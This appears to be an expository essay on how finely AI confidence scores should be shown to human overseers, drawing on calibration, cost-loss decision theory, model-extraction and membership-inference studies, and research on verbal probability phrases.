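# Do Human Overseers Need Precise Confidence Numbers from AI Systems?

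## Confidence scores and the ways of making them coarser

A confidence score is a number that an AI system attaches to an output, meant to give the probability that the output is correct. For example, a skin-image classifier may return "melanoma" with a score of 0.87, and a program that reads invoices may return a total with a score of 0.99. When a person reviews the output before it is acted on, the software can show the score with two decimals, as a whole percentage, as a word or as a colour. The designers' choice of how much detail to show affects the reviewer's decisions and what outsiders can learn about the model.

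A human overseer might be a clerk at an insurance company whose software sorts incoming claims into "pay" and "investigate". The clerk can accept the sorting, check it by opening the file, override it, or escalate the claim to a senior colleague. Checking takes perhaps ten minutes, and accepting a wrong "pay" costs the company money. A confidence score helps with triage, which means giving limited attention first to the cases that most need it. The clerk's decision threshold is the confidence at which the better action changes, for example from checking to accepting. Reliance means acting on the software's output. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones.

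Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots, and several described a confidence indicator as a cue for how much further checking to do themselves. But the interviewees understood the number differently. Some took a percentage as the probability that the response was correct, others as the share of the response that was accurate, or the share that rested on the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. Eight interviews cannot show how common each reading is, but designers cannot count on every overseer having the textbook definition in mind.

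### Where the number comes from

A classifier, a model that assigns inputs to categories, computes a raw value *z* for each possible label. A function called softmax then turns the raw values into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / t) / Σ_j exp(z_j / t)

The label with the largest *p* becomes the prediction, and that *p* commonly serves as the confidence score. The constant *t*, the temperature, is normally 1. The formula does not guarantee that predictions with a score of 0.87 are right 87% of the time. With two labels, a score of 0.8734 at *t* = 1 becomes 0.7243 at *t* = 2, while the predictions and the ranking of cases by confidence stay the same.

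Language models can also express their confidence in words or sentences when suitably prompted, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. The model generates these statements the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so a stated "90%" need not come from a separate calculation. Developers can instead use the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer, but these measure how probable that wording was, and a correct answer can usually be worded in many ways.

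A developer can also train a separate checking model to estimate, from the question and the answer, how likely the answer is to be right. The overseer then depends on two models, and the checking model may do badly on kinds of cases missing from its training data.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it scores at 80% are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, whatever their calibration.

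Suppose the insurance software sorts ten claims and gets eight of them right. In one version it gives every claim a score of 80%. These scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for triage. If the clerk has time to open two files, two picked at random will contain 0.4 errors on average. In another version the software gives 64% to each correct output and 56% to each wrong one. These scores are poorly calibrated, since the outputs scored 64% are all right and those scored 56% are all wrong, but a clerk who opens the two lowest-scored files finds both errors.

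Bad calibration is easier to fix than identical scores. Once the developer knows the pattern, a lookup table can replace 64% with a high number and 56% with a low one, but it can't help when all ten scores are identical. Coarsening can cause this second problem. Rounding 64% and 56% to the nearest ten turns both into 60%, and the clerk must again pick files at random.

Overseers seldom notice bad calibration on their own. Li and colleagues gave 126 people an AI assistant for recognising cities in photographs. The assistant was always right 70% of the time, but its average displayed confidence was 60% for one group (underconfident), 70% for another (calibrated) and 80% for a third (overconfident). Only 29% of the underconfident group and 26% of the overconfident group identified the mismatch. People adopted the overconfident assistant's advice more often (70%) than the calibrated one's (57%)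 or the underconfident one's (40%). The calibrated assistant raised their accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and the other two raised it by about 7. A ten-point error in confidence therefore did measurable harm, but rounding to the nearest whole percentage changes a score by at most half a point.

### One score in six displays

Coarsening a confidence score means reducing the number of distinct values it can take. Here is a score of 0.8734 under six displays, the last three using cut-offs that a designer might choose.

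| Display | Distinct values | Scores that look the same | What the display discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.34% | 10,001 | 87.335% to 87.345% | Any digits past the fourth decimal of the stored number |
| 87% | 101 | 86.5% to 87.5% | The last 0.34 of a point |
| 90% | 11 | 85% to 95% | Up to 5 points in either direction; here the display overstates the score by 2.66 |
| "High" | 3 | 80% to 100% | The position inside the band and, unless a key gives them, the limits of the band |
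| "Likely correct" | One per phrase in the list | 70% to 90% | The number and the limits; readers supply their own meaning of "likely" |
| Green flag | 2 | 80% to 100% | Everything except the side of one cut-off |

The 87% and the 90% are produced by rounding, which makes a score coarser but keeps it on a numerical scale. "High" is a band, a range of scores shown as one category. A designer can also print the band's limits ("80–100%") so that the overseer knows how wide it is. "Likely correct" is a verbal label, a word or phrase that stands for a probability. A flag has two states, and an alarm is a flag that appears in only one of them. Warren and colleagues mocked up several of these formats for their interviews, including high and low labels, percentages of 85% and 30%, a check mark or warning symbol that opened to show more detail, and wording such as "reliable sources agree" or "I can't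 confirm this information".

The loss from coarsening a score depends on both the number of distinct values and where the boundaries between them fall. When scores are rounded to the nearest ten points, 84.9% becomes 80% and 85.1% becomes 90%, so two nearly identical scores look ten points apart, while 85.1% and 94.9% both become 90%. An overseer whose threshold is 88% would check an output shown as 87% but accept the same output shown as 90%. The harm from such an error depends on how close the score is to the threshold.

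A flag goes further and builds in a threshold chosen by its designer. If the flag turns green at 80%, that threshold applies to every overseer, including one for whom a wrong acceptance is ten times as harmful as it is for the others. A percentage leaves the choice of threshold to the person who bears the consequences.

### Why providers send out fewer digits

Many companies sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send inputs and receive outputs and scores. Anyone with access can use the answers to train an imitation of the model, a practice called model extraction. An answer with a score of 0.8734 gives the imitator more information than a label alone. Precise scores can also leak facts about the training data. Models tend to give higher scores to records they were trained on than to new records, so a score can reveal whether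 a particular person's record was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference. If the model was trained on hospital admissions, the score can reveal that the person was a patient.

Rounding confidence scores was an early proposal to stop people from copying models, but it gave limited protection. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that BigML, a commercial service, returned scores with five decimal places and that Amazon returned 16 significant digits. For softmax models, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the quality of the copy. Rounding to three or two decimals weakened the copying, but the copies were still far better than those made from labels alone. For decision trees, which sort cases through a series of splits, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the copying of most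 of the classification trees, but two of the trees were protected only at two decimals. Returning labels alone did not stop copying either, though for simple linear models it raised the number of queries needed about fiftyfold. Two decimals on a scale from 0 to 1 are whole percentages, so for softmax models even a display of "87%" gave only partial protection.

In early results, coarser scores protected training data even less. Shokri and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, built a test that distinguished a shopping-data model's training records from other records with 92% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The test's accuracy was still 92% when scores were rounded to three decimals, and 89% when they were rounded to one decimal, the equivalent of the "90%" display. When the model returned only its top label, the test still reached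 66%. For a model of Texas hospital stays, the four figures were 83%, 83%, 81% and 73%. Regularization, a training penalty that discourages a model from memorising individual records, worked better than rounding. It cut the test's accuracy on the shopping data to 77% at a setting that also raised the model's accuracy on new records from 66% to 72%. *Use the Spear as a Shield* (2020) similarly reports that rounding scores to steps of 0.001 gave no protection and steps of 0.01 gave a little.

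Researchers then studied what can still be learned without the score. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) uses the term "confidence-masking" for rounding scores, returning only the few highest, or deliberately distorting them. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, warns that such masking may give too little privacy because tests that use only labels still work well. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on an image classifier with a defence called HAMP, which removes all information about confidence and keeps only the order of the labels. A label-only test still identified 28.5% of the training records that the researchers had planted with wrong labels, at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. These are an extreme case, and ordinary records should be harder to find. However,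 when the researchers instead filtered out conspicuous records during training, the same test found only 0.95% of the planted records.

The newest broad comparison of methods for copying models covers only graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, such as papers that cite one another. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve copying methods against twelve defences on ten datasets. When the service returned only labels, the copies agreed with the original nearly as often as copies of an undefended model did, within about five percentage points. Rounding the scores to two bits, which leaves four possible levels, cut the agreement of some weaker methods by a further 5 to 15 points and, by the researchers' summary, had little effect on the strong ones. Their detailed results show a somewhat larger effect in at least one case. On Cora, a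 citation dataset, one of the strongest methods reached 87% agreement under two-bit rounding and 93% with labels alone. Rounding also made the model less accurate for legitimate users. On CiteSeer, another citation dataset, its accuracy was 54% with two-bit scores and 69% with labels alone. Rounding this coarse can give the top two labels equal scores, so the right answer may be lost.

None of these tests involved a large language model, so the results may not carry over. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that judging whether a defence that alters outputs works depends on the attacker one assumes, including how many queries that attacker can make. Still, the security case for showing overseers rounded scores looks weak, because mild rounding gives little protection and even removing the score leaves much of the leak in place. That case also applies only when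 the overseer is an outside customer using the model through an API. A hospital that runs its own model on its own machines can show its doctors exact scores without exposing those scores to outsiders.

The other reason to coarsen a score is to avoid implying more precision than operators can usually verify. Checking that outputs with a score near 0.8734 are correct about that often requires collecting such outputs and counting the errors. For a margin of *w* either way, at the usual 95% level, this takes roughly *n* = 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*w*² cases. With *p* = 0.8734, a margin of five percentage points takes about 180 cases, one point about 4,400, and one hundredth of a point about 44 million. Few operators have 44 million checked outputs in one narrow slice of the scale, so almost nobody could have verified the ".34" in "87.34%", but an overseer may read it as a sign of careful measurement.

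### Scores for the eye and scores for a rule

Digits that mean nothing as part of a probability can still help put cases in order. If the insurer's software sorts a queue of 500 claims by score, least certain first, a claim scored 0.8734 comes before one scored 0.8741. No clerk could do anything sensible with that difference, but over many such pairs the order may be slightly better than chance. If the software rounded the scores to the nearest ten percentage points before sorting, there would be at most eleven distinct scores, and large groups of tied claims would come up in arbitrary order.

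The same holds for cut-offs. Suppose the software automatically pays every claim with a score of at least 0.88 and sends the rest to the clerk. A claim with a stored score of 0.8734 goes to the clerk, but if the software first rounds scores to the nearest ten percent, the score becomes 0.9 and the software pays the claim without anyone seeing it. The clerk's screen can show "high", "87%" or nothing at all without changing which claims reach the clerk. The clerk and the software may therefore need different levels of precision, and the software can use the precise score even when the screen shows a coarse one.

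## What a perfectly rational overseer loses from rounding

For each claim, the insurance clerk can accept the software's output or open the file and check it. Let a check cost C, and let accepting a wrong output cost L. If the output has probability *p* of being correct, accepting it costs (1 − *p*)L on average. Checking costs C whatever *p* is, provided that a check always finds the error. Accepting is therefore the cheaper action when

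*p* > *t* = 1 − C/L

and *t* is the clerk's decision threshold. With C = $10 and L = $100, *t* is 0.9. At a score of 0.87 the clerk should check, because accepting would cost $13 on average. At 0.95 the clerk should accept, at an average cost of $5. If a check finds only half of the errors, it saves half as much, and the threshold drops to 0.8.

Weather forecasters have long used the same reasoning. In their cost-loss model, a user can pay C for protection against bad weather or risk losing L, and should pay when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model to the early twentieth century and lists two obvious simplifications, which also apply to the clerk. The model assumes that every consequence has a price and that the user cares only about the long-run average.

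Here, a perfectly rational overseer knows C and L, knows how the software produced the display, and always takes the action with the lower expected cost. Rounding can never help this overseer, because anyone who sees 0.8734 can round it to 90% and then follow any strategy available to a clerk who sees only "90%".

The statistician David Blackwell proved a general version of this in 1951. One source of information is at least as useful as another to every rational decision maker, whatever the stakes, exactly when someone could produce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding random noise. For many pairs of displays, neither can be produced from the other. An overseer who sees a score rounded to "90%" can't tell whether it was above or below 0.9, and one who sees only a flag that turns green at 0.9 can't tell a score of 0.6 from one of 0.8. Which display is better depends on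 how serious each kind of mistake is for the overseer.

### The price of a band

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information in the same way, as the lowest expected loss a person can reach without a signal minus the lowest they can reach with it. If the clerk's scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the best policy without scores is to check every claim, at $10 each. With exact scores, the clerk checks the 80% of claims that score below 0.9 and accepts the rest at an average cost of $5. This lowers the overall average to $9, so the exact scores are worth $1 per claim. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls this ideal user's performance the rational agent benchmark, which is an upper limit on the expected performance of anyone restricted to the same signals.

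If the software rounds scores to the nearest ten points, a claim shown as 90% has a score between 0.85 and 0.95. The average is 0.9, the clerk's threshold, so accepting and checking both cost $10 on average. With exact scores, the clerk would check the lower half for $10 each and accept the upper half at an average cost of $7.50, or $8.75 overall. Rounding therefore costs $1.25 on each claim shown as 90%. It costs nothing on the others, because even with exact scores the clerk should check every claim shown as 80% and accept every claim shown as 100%.

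More generally, taking the wrong action at a score *p* costs L × |*p* − *t*|. Suppose a band starts at *a*, has width *w*, and contains evenly spread scores. A clerk who accepts everything in the band should have checked the claims between *a* and *t*, and loses an average of L(*t* − *a*)²/(2*w*) per claim in the band. This average is highest when *t* is in the middle of the band, where it equals L*w*/8, the $1.25 above. A clerk whose checks cost $12 has a threshold of 0.88 and loses only 45 cents per claim in the same band. If the scores bunch at the two ends of the band, the loss can reach L*w*/4, or $2.50, which is the maximum for any distribution of scores.

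Rounding loses nothing when a boundary between bands falls exactly on the decision threshold *t*. With *t* at 0.9, the two bands "below 0.9" and "0.9 or above" lead this clerk to the same decisions as a score with sixteen digits.

Halving the width of the bands cuts the loss to a quarter, because it halves both the number of affected claims and the loss on each. Rounding to tens costs 25 cents averaged over all claims, a quarter of what the score was worth. Rounding to whole percentages costs a quarter of a cent.

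Replacing calibrated scores with the average of their band also raises the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and what happened (1 or 0). The increase is *w*²/12, or 0.0008 for rounding to tens. Richardson credits the meteorologist Allan Murphy with showing in 1966 that the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over always quoting the average frequency, equals the total value of the forecasts to a population of users whose ratios C/L are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the clerk, the average loss over all possible thresholds is half the rise in the Brier score times L, or about 4 cents. Many people lose nothing, while the few whose threshold lies in the middle of a band lose more than that average.

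### Overseers with other thresholds

The two-band display worked because its designer knew the clerk's threshold. The table compares the average cost per claim with the average cost under an exact score, for four clerks who differ only in what a check costs them. Scores are again spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and L is $100 throughout.

| Cost of a check | Threshold | No score at all | Flag that turns green at 0.9 | Nearest ten points | Whole percentages |
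|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.70 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $0.25 | $0.0025 |
| $20 | 0.80 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.0025 |
| $10 | 0.90 | $1.00 | $0 | $0.25 | $0.0025 |
| $5 | 0.95 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0 | $0.0025 |

The clerk with a threshold of 0.9 loses nothing by using the flag, but the clerks at 0.7 and 0.95 do no better with it than with no score. Rounding to tens avoids a loss only by luck, but no clerk in the table loses more than 25 cents from it.

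Richardson found the same pattern in real forecasts. A yes-or-no forecast of more than a millimetre of rain, five days ahead, gave users with a C/L near 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. When each user could apply their own threshold to a probability forecast, every user gained more than from the yes-or-no forecast, and a much wider range of users gained something. Part of that gain came from better information, since the probabilities drew on many runs of the weather model and the yes-or-no forecast on one. But when Richardson converted the same probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts at a fixed cut of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each cut again served only some of the users.

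Thresholds in practice also tend to cluster near one end of the scale. The ratios that Richardson collected from studies of real decisions include 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. An overseer with ratios like these would accept an AI system's output only above a confidence of somewhere between 0.875 and 0.99. Rounding to tens displays everything from 0.95 upwards as "100%", and many of these thresholds lie in that band. Narrowing the band has limited benefit, because an overseer whose threshold lies in its middle loses a quarter of the cost of a check per case in it, whatever its width. Near the top of the scale, the useful precision is in the error rate, which is ten times higher at 99% confidence than at 99.9%, even though the two figures look nearly alike.

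Weather forecasting offers a rough test of how fine the scale should be. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs that produce rain becomes the probability of rain. Ten runs can yield only 11 probabilities, and fifty can yield 51. In an idealised calculation, Richardson found that going from ten runs to fifty helped all users. Going beyond fifty added little for an event that happens half the time, but several hundred runs could still help for an event that happens one time in a hundred, and for users with low ratios. Small sets of runs also produce noisier probabilities, so the comparison overstates the loss from a coarser scale alone.

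Stakes can also vary from case to case for one overseer. If wrongly accepting a claim costs $50, $100 or $1,000 depending on its size, and a check costs $10, the clerk should accept claims scored above 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 respectively. A claim scored 0.995 should be accepted at all three sizes. But if the clerk sees only "90–100%" and assumes the midpoint, accepting a $1,000 claim appears to cost $50 on average, so the clerk pays for an unnecessary check. The software could avoid this by calculating the threshold for each claim and flagging those worth checking. A rational clerk would lose nothing by seeing only the flag, as long as the software knows the costs and everything the clerk knows about the claim.

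### Combining the score with other evidence

Clerks often do know something more, which is the most serious difficulty for coarse displays. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give the rule a rational person follows when their own evidence is independent of the AI system's score, given whether the output is correct. The person converts the score *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies them by the ratio of how often that evidence appears with correct outputs to how often it appears with wrong ones.

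If a mismatched signature appears on 20% of wrongly sorted claims and 1% of correctly sorted ones, seeing one multiplies the odds of an error by 20. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the claim is sorted correctly. The mismatch reduces them to 99 to 20, a probability of 0.83, so the clerk with a threshold of 0.9 should check the claim. A score of 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1, which fall to 999 to 20, a probability of 0.98, so the clerk should accept. If the display shows both scores as "95–100%", the clerk has to treat both claims the same way, which is wrong for one of them. When scores are spread evenly across the band, they average 0.975. The mismatch lowers that to 0.66, so the clerk checks every claim in the band that has a mismatched signature. For the claim scored 0.999, checking costs $10, while accepting has an expected cost of about $2.

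Signature mismatches turn up on only about one in a hundred claims scored this high, so the exact score would save the clerk an average of about half a cent per claim in the band.

Weak clues that turn up often do more damage, at least to a display with a single cutoff. Suppose a receipt is missing from 60% of wrongly sorted claims and 30% of correctly sorted ones. The clerk should then accept a claim without a receipt only if its score is at least 0.947, and a claim with a receipt if its score is at least 0.837. A flag that turns green at 0.9 costs the clerk nothing without this clue, but about 30 cents per claim with it, because the flag can't show which scores lie between 0.837 and 0.947. Rounding to tens costs less than a cent, partly because both new thresholds happen to fall near the edges of rounding bands. But wherever the thresholds fall, and however strong the clue, rounding to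 tens can't cost more than the 25 cents it costs a clerk with no clues, because the clue divides the $100 at stake between two thresholds without adding to it. This limit holds only if the scores are spread evenly and the clue is independent of the score.

*Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) covers the general case. It considers a referee who must decide whether a player committed a foul, using a blurred view of the collision and the player's past rate of fouling. The referee can't remember every player's rate and so sorts players into K categories, each with one representative rate. The referee's view of a collision can come out at any strength, so there is always some view for which a small change in the assumed rate changes the call. The loss is therefore zero only when the assumed rate equals the true one. Unlike the clerk, who lost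 nothing with a cut at exactly 0.9, the referee loses something with any set of categories. Varshney and Varshney prove that additional categories, if well placed, never make the referee worse off, and that with many categories the loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/K². Going from ten categories to twenty would cut it to about a quarter. The best categories are narrower where players are common and where a small mistake about the rate does more harm.

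A score that would be useless alone can also become valuable when the overseer has other evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a rare disease that a doctor treats only above a certain probability. Perhaps neither the AI system's evidence nor the doctor's is ever strong enough alone to reach that probability, but the two together can be. A designer who looked only at the AI system's scores would see that none crossed the threshold and might conclude that a single label, "low", could replace them all.

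This assumes that the two sets of evidence are independent, and often they aren't. If the software has already lowered its score because the receipt is missing, a clerk who notices the gap and lowers the score again counts the missing receipt twice. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describe a related failure that affects even careful people. People naturally trust an output more when its score is higher and when their own confidence is higher. But even if a score is perfectly calibrated overall, outputs on which both are higher can be correct less often than outputs on which both are lower. When that happens, nobody who follows the natural pattern can make the best decisions. The largest such reversal, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez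 call the maximum alignment error, limits how good that person's decisions can be. In their card-game experiment, better-aligned scores were associated with better decisions.

The 2023 paper shows that a developer can prevent such reversals by calibrating the score separately at each level of the person's own confidence. Adding digits to the score does not prevent them. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows that when the alignment is perfect, people can learn from fewer cases how best to use the score.

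### How many digits a score can support

So far we have assumed that every digit of the AI's confidence is accurate, but verifying fine digits takes more checked outputs than most operators have. With 100 test cases where the stated confidence is near 0.9, the observed share of correct outputs has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be 0.87 or 0.93.

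Rounding to tens moves the clerk's scores by 2.9 points on average (as a root mean square, like the standard error), about as much as the uncertainty from 100 test cases. Combined with that uncertainty, rounding to tens nearly doubles the total squared error, rounding to the nearest five points adds 23%, and rounding to whole percentages adds 1%. A display whose steps are about as wide as the standard error therefore loses very little, and anything much finer shows digits that the test data can't support. Rounding still adds a little uncertainty, so a rational clerk who knew the standard error would prefer the exact score if it took no extra effort to use.

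Scores near the top of the scale take more test cases to check. The signature example depended on telling 0.99 from 0.999, and 100 test cases are too few to do that. A system that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance of making no errors in 100 cases, but one that is right 99% of the time still has a 37% chance. To justify accepting a claim despite the mismatch, the clerk needs a confidence above 0.9945. Showing at the usual 95% level that outputs with a given score are that reliable takes about 540 test cases with no errors.

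A developer needs fewer test cases if they fit one smooth curve to the whole confidence scale, as the single temperature constant does for a classifier, because cases at 0.8 then contribute to the estimate at 0.9. The accuracy of the digits then depends on the curve having the right shape near the top of the scale, where there are few errors to test it against.

Limited data can also justify coarse decisions. The economists Al-Najjar and Pai study decision makers who choose rules that vary only coarsely with their information, because a finer rule fitted to few cases would mostly reflect chance features of those cases. In their model, how coarse the rule should be depends mainly on the amount of data. They also find that a decision maker may choose a coarser rule when the stakes go up, although the cost-loss arithmetic alone would suggest a finer one.

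### Where real people depart from the ideal

Unlike the rational clerk, a real clerk needs time to read and weigh a number. At $10 for a ten-minute check, each second costs about 1.7 cents. Exact scores save 25 cents per claim compared with rounding to tens, which is the cost of about 15 seconds of the clerk's time. Compared with whole percentages, they save a quarter of a cent, the cost of about a sixth of a second, which is less time than it takes to read a third digit.

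Real clerks are also inconsistent. Someone with a threshold of 0.9 may act on one claim as if it were 0.85 and on the next as if it were 0.95. If the working threshold varies around the right one with a standard deviation of five points, this costs 25 cents per claim, as much as rounding to tens costs a perfectly consistent clerk. A flag that turns green at 0.9 would remove this loss, since the clerk would no longer have to compare a number with a threshold.

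People may also give an AI system's evidence too much or too little weight, and *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) shows mathematically that hiding detail can then help. A clerk who gives the evidence double weight in effect squares the odds, and treats a score of 0.75 as if it were 0.9. The clerk then accepts far too many claims and loses an average of $2.25 per claim compared with the ideal, which is worse than having no score at all. If the display shows only whether the score is above 0.9, the clerk follows it and loses nothing, because claims the clerk would wrongly accept, such as those scored 0.8, are grouped with claims that obviously need a check.

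The opposite bias is harder to correct. A clerk who gives the score half its proper weight treats 0.95 as about 0.81 and accepts nothing below 0.988. Exact scores are then worth only 23 cents of the possible $1. A flag at 0.9 is worth nothing because the clerk doesn't trust it enough to skip the check. Dreyfuss and Hoong's solution is to raise the cut until the clerk will follow it. Here the cut ends up at about 0.972, which makes the flag worth 48 cents. The designer needs to know how biased the clerk is, and a cut that suits one clerk will not suit a colleague with the opposite bias.

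A confident score can also make people stop looking. Agarwal and colleagues plot V(*x*), the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated score *x*. For a rational person with independent evidence and constant effort, the curve is convex, or bowl-shaped. Coarsening replaces several scores with their average, and on a convex curve the probability of a correct decision at the average score is never higher than the average of the probabilities at the original scores, so coarsening can't help. If a high score makes people skip their own inquiries, the curve can bulge upwards in places, and a vaguer score produces better decisions there. Agarwal and colleagues did find that people made less effort when scores were confident, but the effect was too weak to make vaguer scores better.

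The two teams tested their theories and got different results. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists decided more accurately when they saw only whether the score was above or below a well-chosen threshold than when they saw the full score. Agarwal and colleagues' online fact-checkers did no better with coarser scores. The studies involved different tasks and people, but the participants also differed in what they knew. The loan specialists had no useful information beyond the AI system's score, whereas the fact-checkers did. People with such information need to know how strong the score is to weigh it against their own evidence. When people have nothing to add, coarsening mostly stops them from departing from the score, and the software could have made the decision without them.

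## Experiments on numbers, words and ranges in human judgment

Psychologists compared precise and vague statements of probability long before anyone had to decide how to display an AI system's confidence score. In the usual experiment, they describe the same uncertainty in two formats, such as "70%" and "likely", and compare how people respond. Words do badly in experiments that measure what people take the message to mean, but surprisingly well in those that measure how good people's choices are after reading it.

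None of the participants checked an AI system's output, and most made only a few decisions. A clerk who sees "likely correct" on thousands of claims, and finds out how many were wrong, may learn how often the phrase is right in that system. The experiments can't show whether or how quickly this happens.

### What people take a phrase to mean

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to invade Cuba and agreed among themselves that it had about a 30% chance of success. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount, their written report to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

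In *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, Budescu and Wallsten (1995) review the experiments on such misunderstandings, many of them their own. How people interpret a phrase depends partly on how common they think the event is. People attached a higher number to "probable" when it described snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. Across nine phrases, the average effect of context was more than 11 percentage points, while rounding a score to the nearest ten moves it by five points at most. A clerk who thinks fraud is rare would probably read "likely fraud" as a lower probability than a colleague who sees fraud every day.

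How people interpret a phrase also depends on the number of possible outcomes. They took "even chance" to mean about 50% when there were two outcomes and about 25% when there were four, which could confuse someone reading the output of a four-label classifier. Most people also gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a gain than when it described a loss. The findings on severity conflict. One group of researchers found that people read higher probabilities into phrases about serious illnesses, another found the reverse, and cancer patients in a third study read the phrases similarly for death and for illness.

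Senders and receivers of probability phrases also interpret them differently. In one experiment, one member of each pair saw a wheel with part of its area marked as winning and described the chance of winning to a partner who couldn't see it. When both later translated the phrases into numbers, the receivers' numbers were generally closer to 50% than the senders'. An overseer may therefore interpret a phrase that a designer chose to mean 95% as a lower probability.

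Many organisations try to standardise probability phrases with a lexicon, an official list that gives each phrase a range of probabilities. The US Director of National Intelligence, for example, lets "very likely" cover probabilities as low as 80%. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, instead built lists from evidence of how people already interpret each phrase. Readers understood these lists better than the official ones used by the UN's climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence. Budescu and Wallsten also describe an experiment in which people disagreed less about 19 phrases when they saw them ranked than in random order.

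Dhami and Mandel, in a review of the field, conclude that printing the official range beside the phrase doesn't clear up the misunderstanding. Overseers who see "high (80–100%)" may thus still have different ideas of "high". A designer who wants to admit imprecision can leave out the word and show only "80–100%", or "90%, give or take 10". Dhami and Mandel also find that people want precise numbers when a decision has serious consequences.

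### Sending words and asking for numbers

People tend to want numbers from others but give words themselves. The best-known demonstration is Erev and Cohen's *Verbal versus numerical probabilities* (1990), as summarised by Budescu and Wallsten. Three of four basketball experts used words unprompted for almost every prediction, as did 14 of 21 students who had to pass on their own judgments. But of 36 people who had to act on the experts' predictions, 27 always chose to look at the numbers and only four always chose the words. Of these decision makers, 47% preferred to send words and receive numbers, and almost nobody had the opposite preferences. Another study found a similar split in medicine, where 50 of 66 physicians preferred to state likelihoods in words, while 38 of 64 patients preferred to hear numbers.

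Budescu and Wallsten explain the pattern by noting that speakers can use words to convey vague opinions, while listeners trust numbers more because they know that people use words differently. In their survey of 442 students, people said they would switch to numbers when they had solid evidence or when the occasion was important enough to justify the effort. Unlike a human speaker, most AI systems already have a number and would have to convert it into a word. The speaker's reason for using words applies to these systems only to the extent that the score's digits are unverified.

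### Bets on numbers and on words

In betting experiments, people mostly decided as well with phrases as with numbers, which makes a preference for numbers matter less. In 1988 Budescu, Wallsten and a colleague showed people 11 wheels with different winning areas and found the number and the phrase that best described each wheel for each person. The same people then bid for lotteries, or rated how attractive they were, using these numbers or phrases as descriptions of the chances. With numbers they won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less on average, but their bids and ratings were almost identical.

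This was an easy test for words, because each person read phrases that they themselves had matched to the wheels. In 1990, Budescu and Wallsten ran a harder test with the pairs described above, in which one person chose the phrase and another bet on it. The average bids and expected gains were still the same in both formats. Erev and Cohen's 36 students used the experts' forecasts to rank sets of eight gambles on real basketball events, and the format made no difference to their expected winnings. In a 1994 experiment, people ranked gambles on events in a video game, and their profits were again practically identical in both formats.

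Budescu and Wallsten report one exception. When an event had four possible outcomes instead of two, people who received words estimated less accurately how often it would happen in 100 tries.

Equal averages are puzzling when people disagree so much about what phrases mean. Budescu and Wallsten propose an explanation based on a curve showing how well a phrase fits each probability for a given person. They suggest that someone acting on the phrase considers only the probabilities that fit well enough, then picks one more or less at random, with the best-fitting values the most likely. They tested this on ten people who chose between a gamble with its odds shown on a wheel and one with its odds described by a phrase. For nine of the ten, the predicted and actual frequencies of each choice differed by only 0.01 on average.

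Suppose the insurance clerk reads "very likely correct" as any probability from 0.80 to 0.95, and accepts a claim without checking it only if the probability seems to be above 0.9. If the clerk picks a value from that range uniformly at random each time, a third of the claims with this label will seem to be above the threshold. The clerk will accept those and check the rest, though nothing on the screen distinguishes them.

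The bids in the 1990 experiment had this kind of scatter, and the variance of a person's bids was 2.44 times as large with words as with numbers. How much money such scatter loses depends on the task. The clerk's loss grows in proportion to the variance of the working threshold, so a clerk who loses 25 cents per claim to inconsistency with numbers would lose about 61 cents with words if the same ratio held. The researchers' pairs lost nothing measurable, perhaps because a slightly wrong bid for a lottery costs very little.

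Differences in how people respond to the same description can be useful. In an experiment with groups of seven, one member saw a wheel with three sectors and described the chances to three others, who each bet privately. When the group earned most if its members bet differently, the describers put the chances into words more and more often. But insurers and hospitals usually want their staff to treat the same case the same way.

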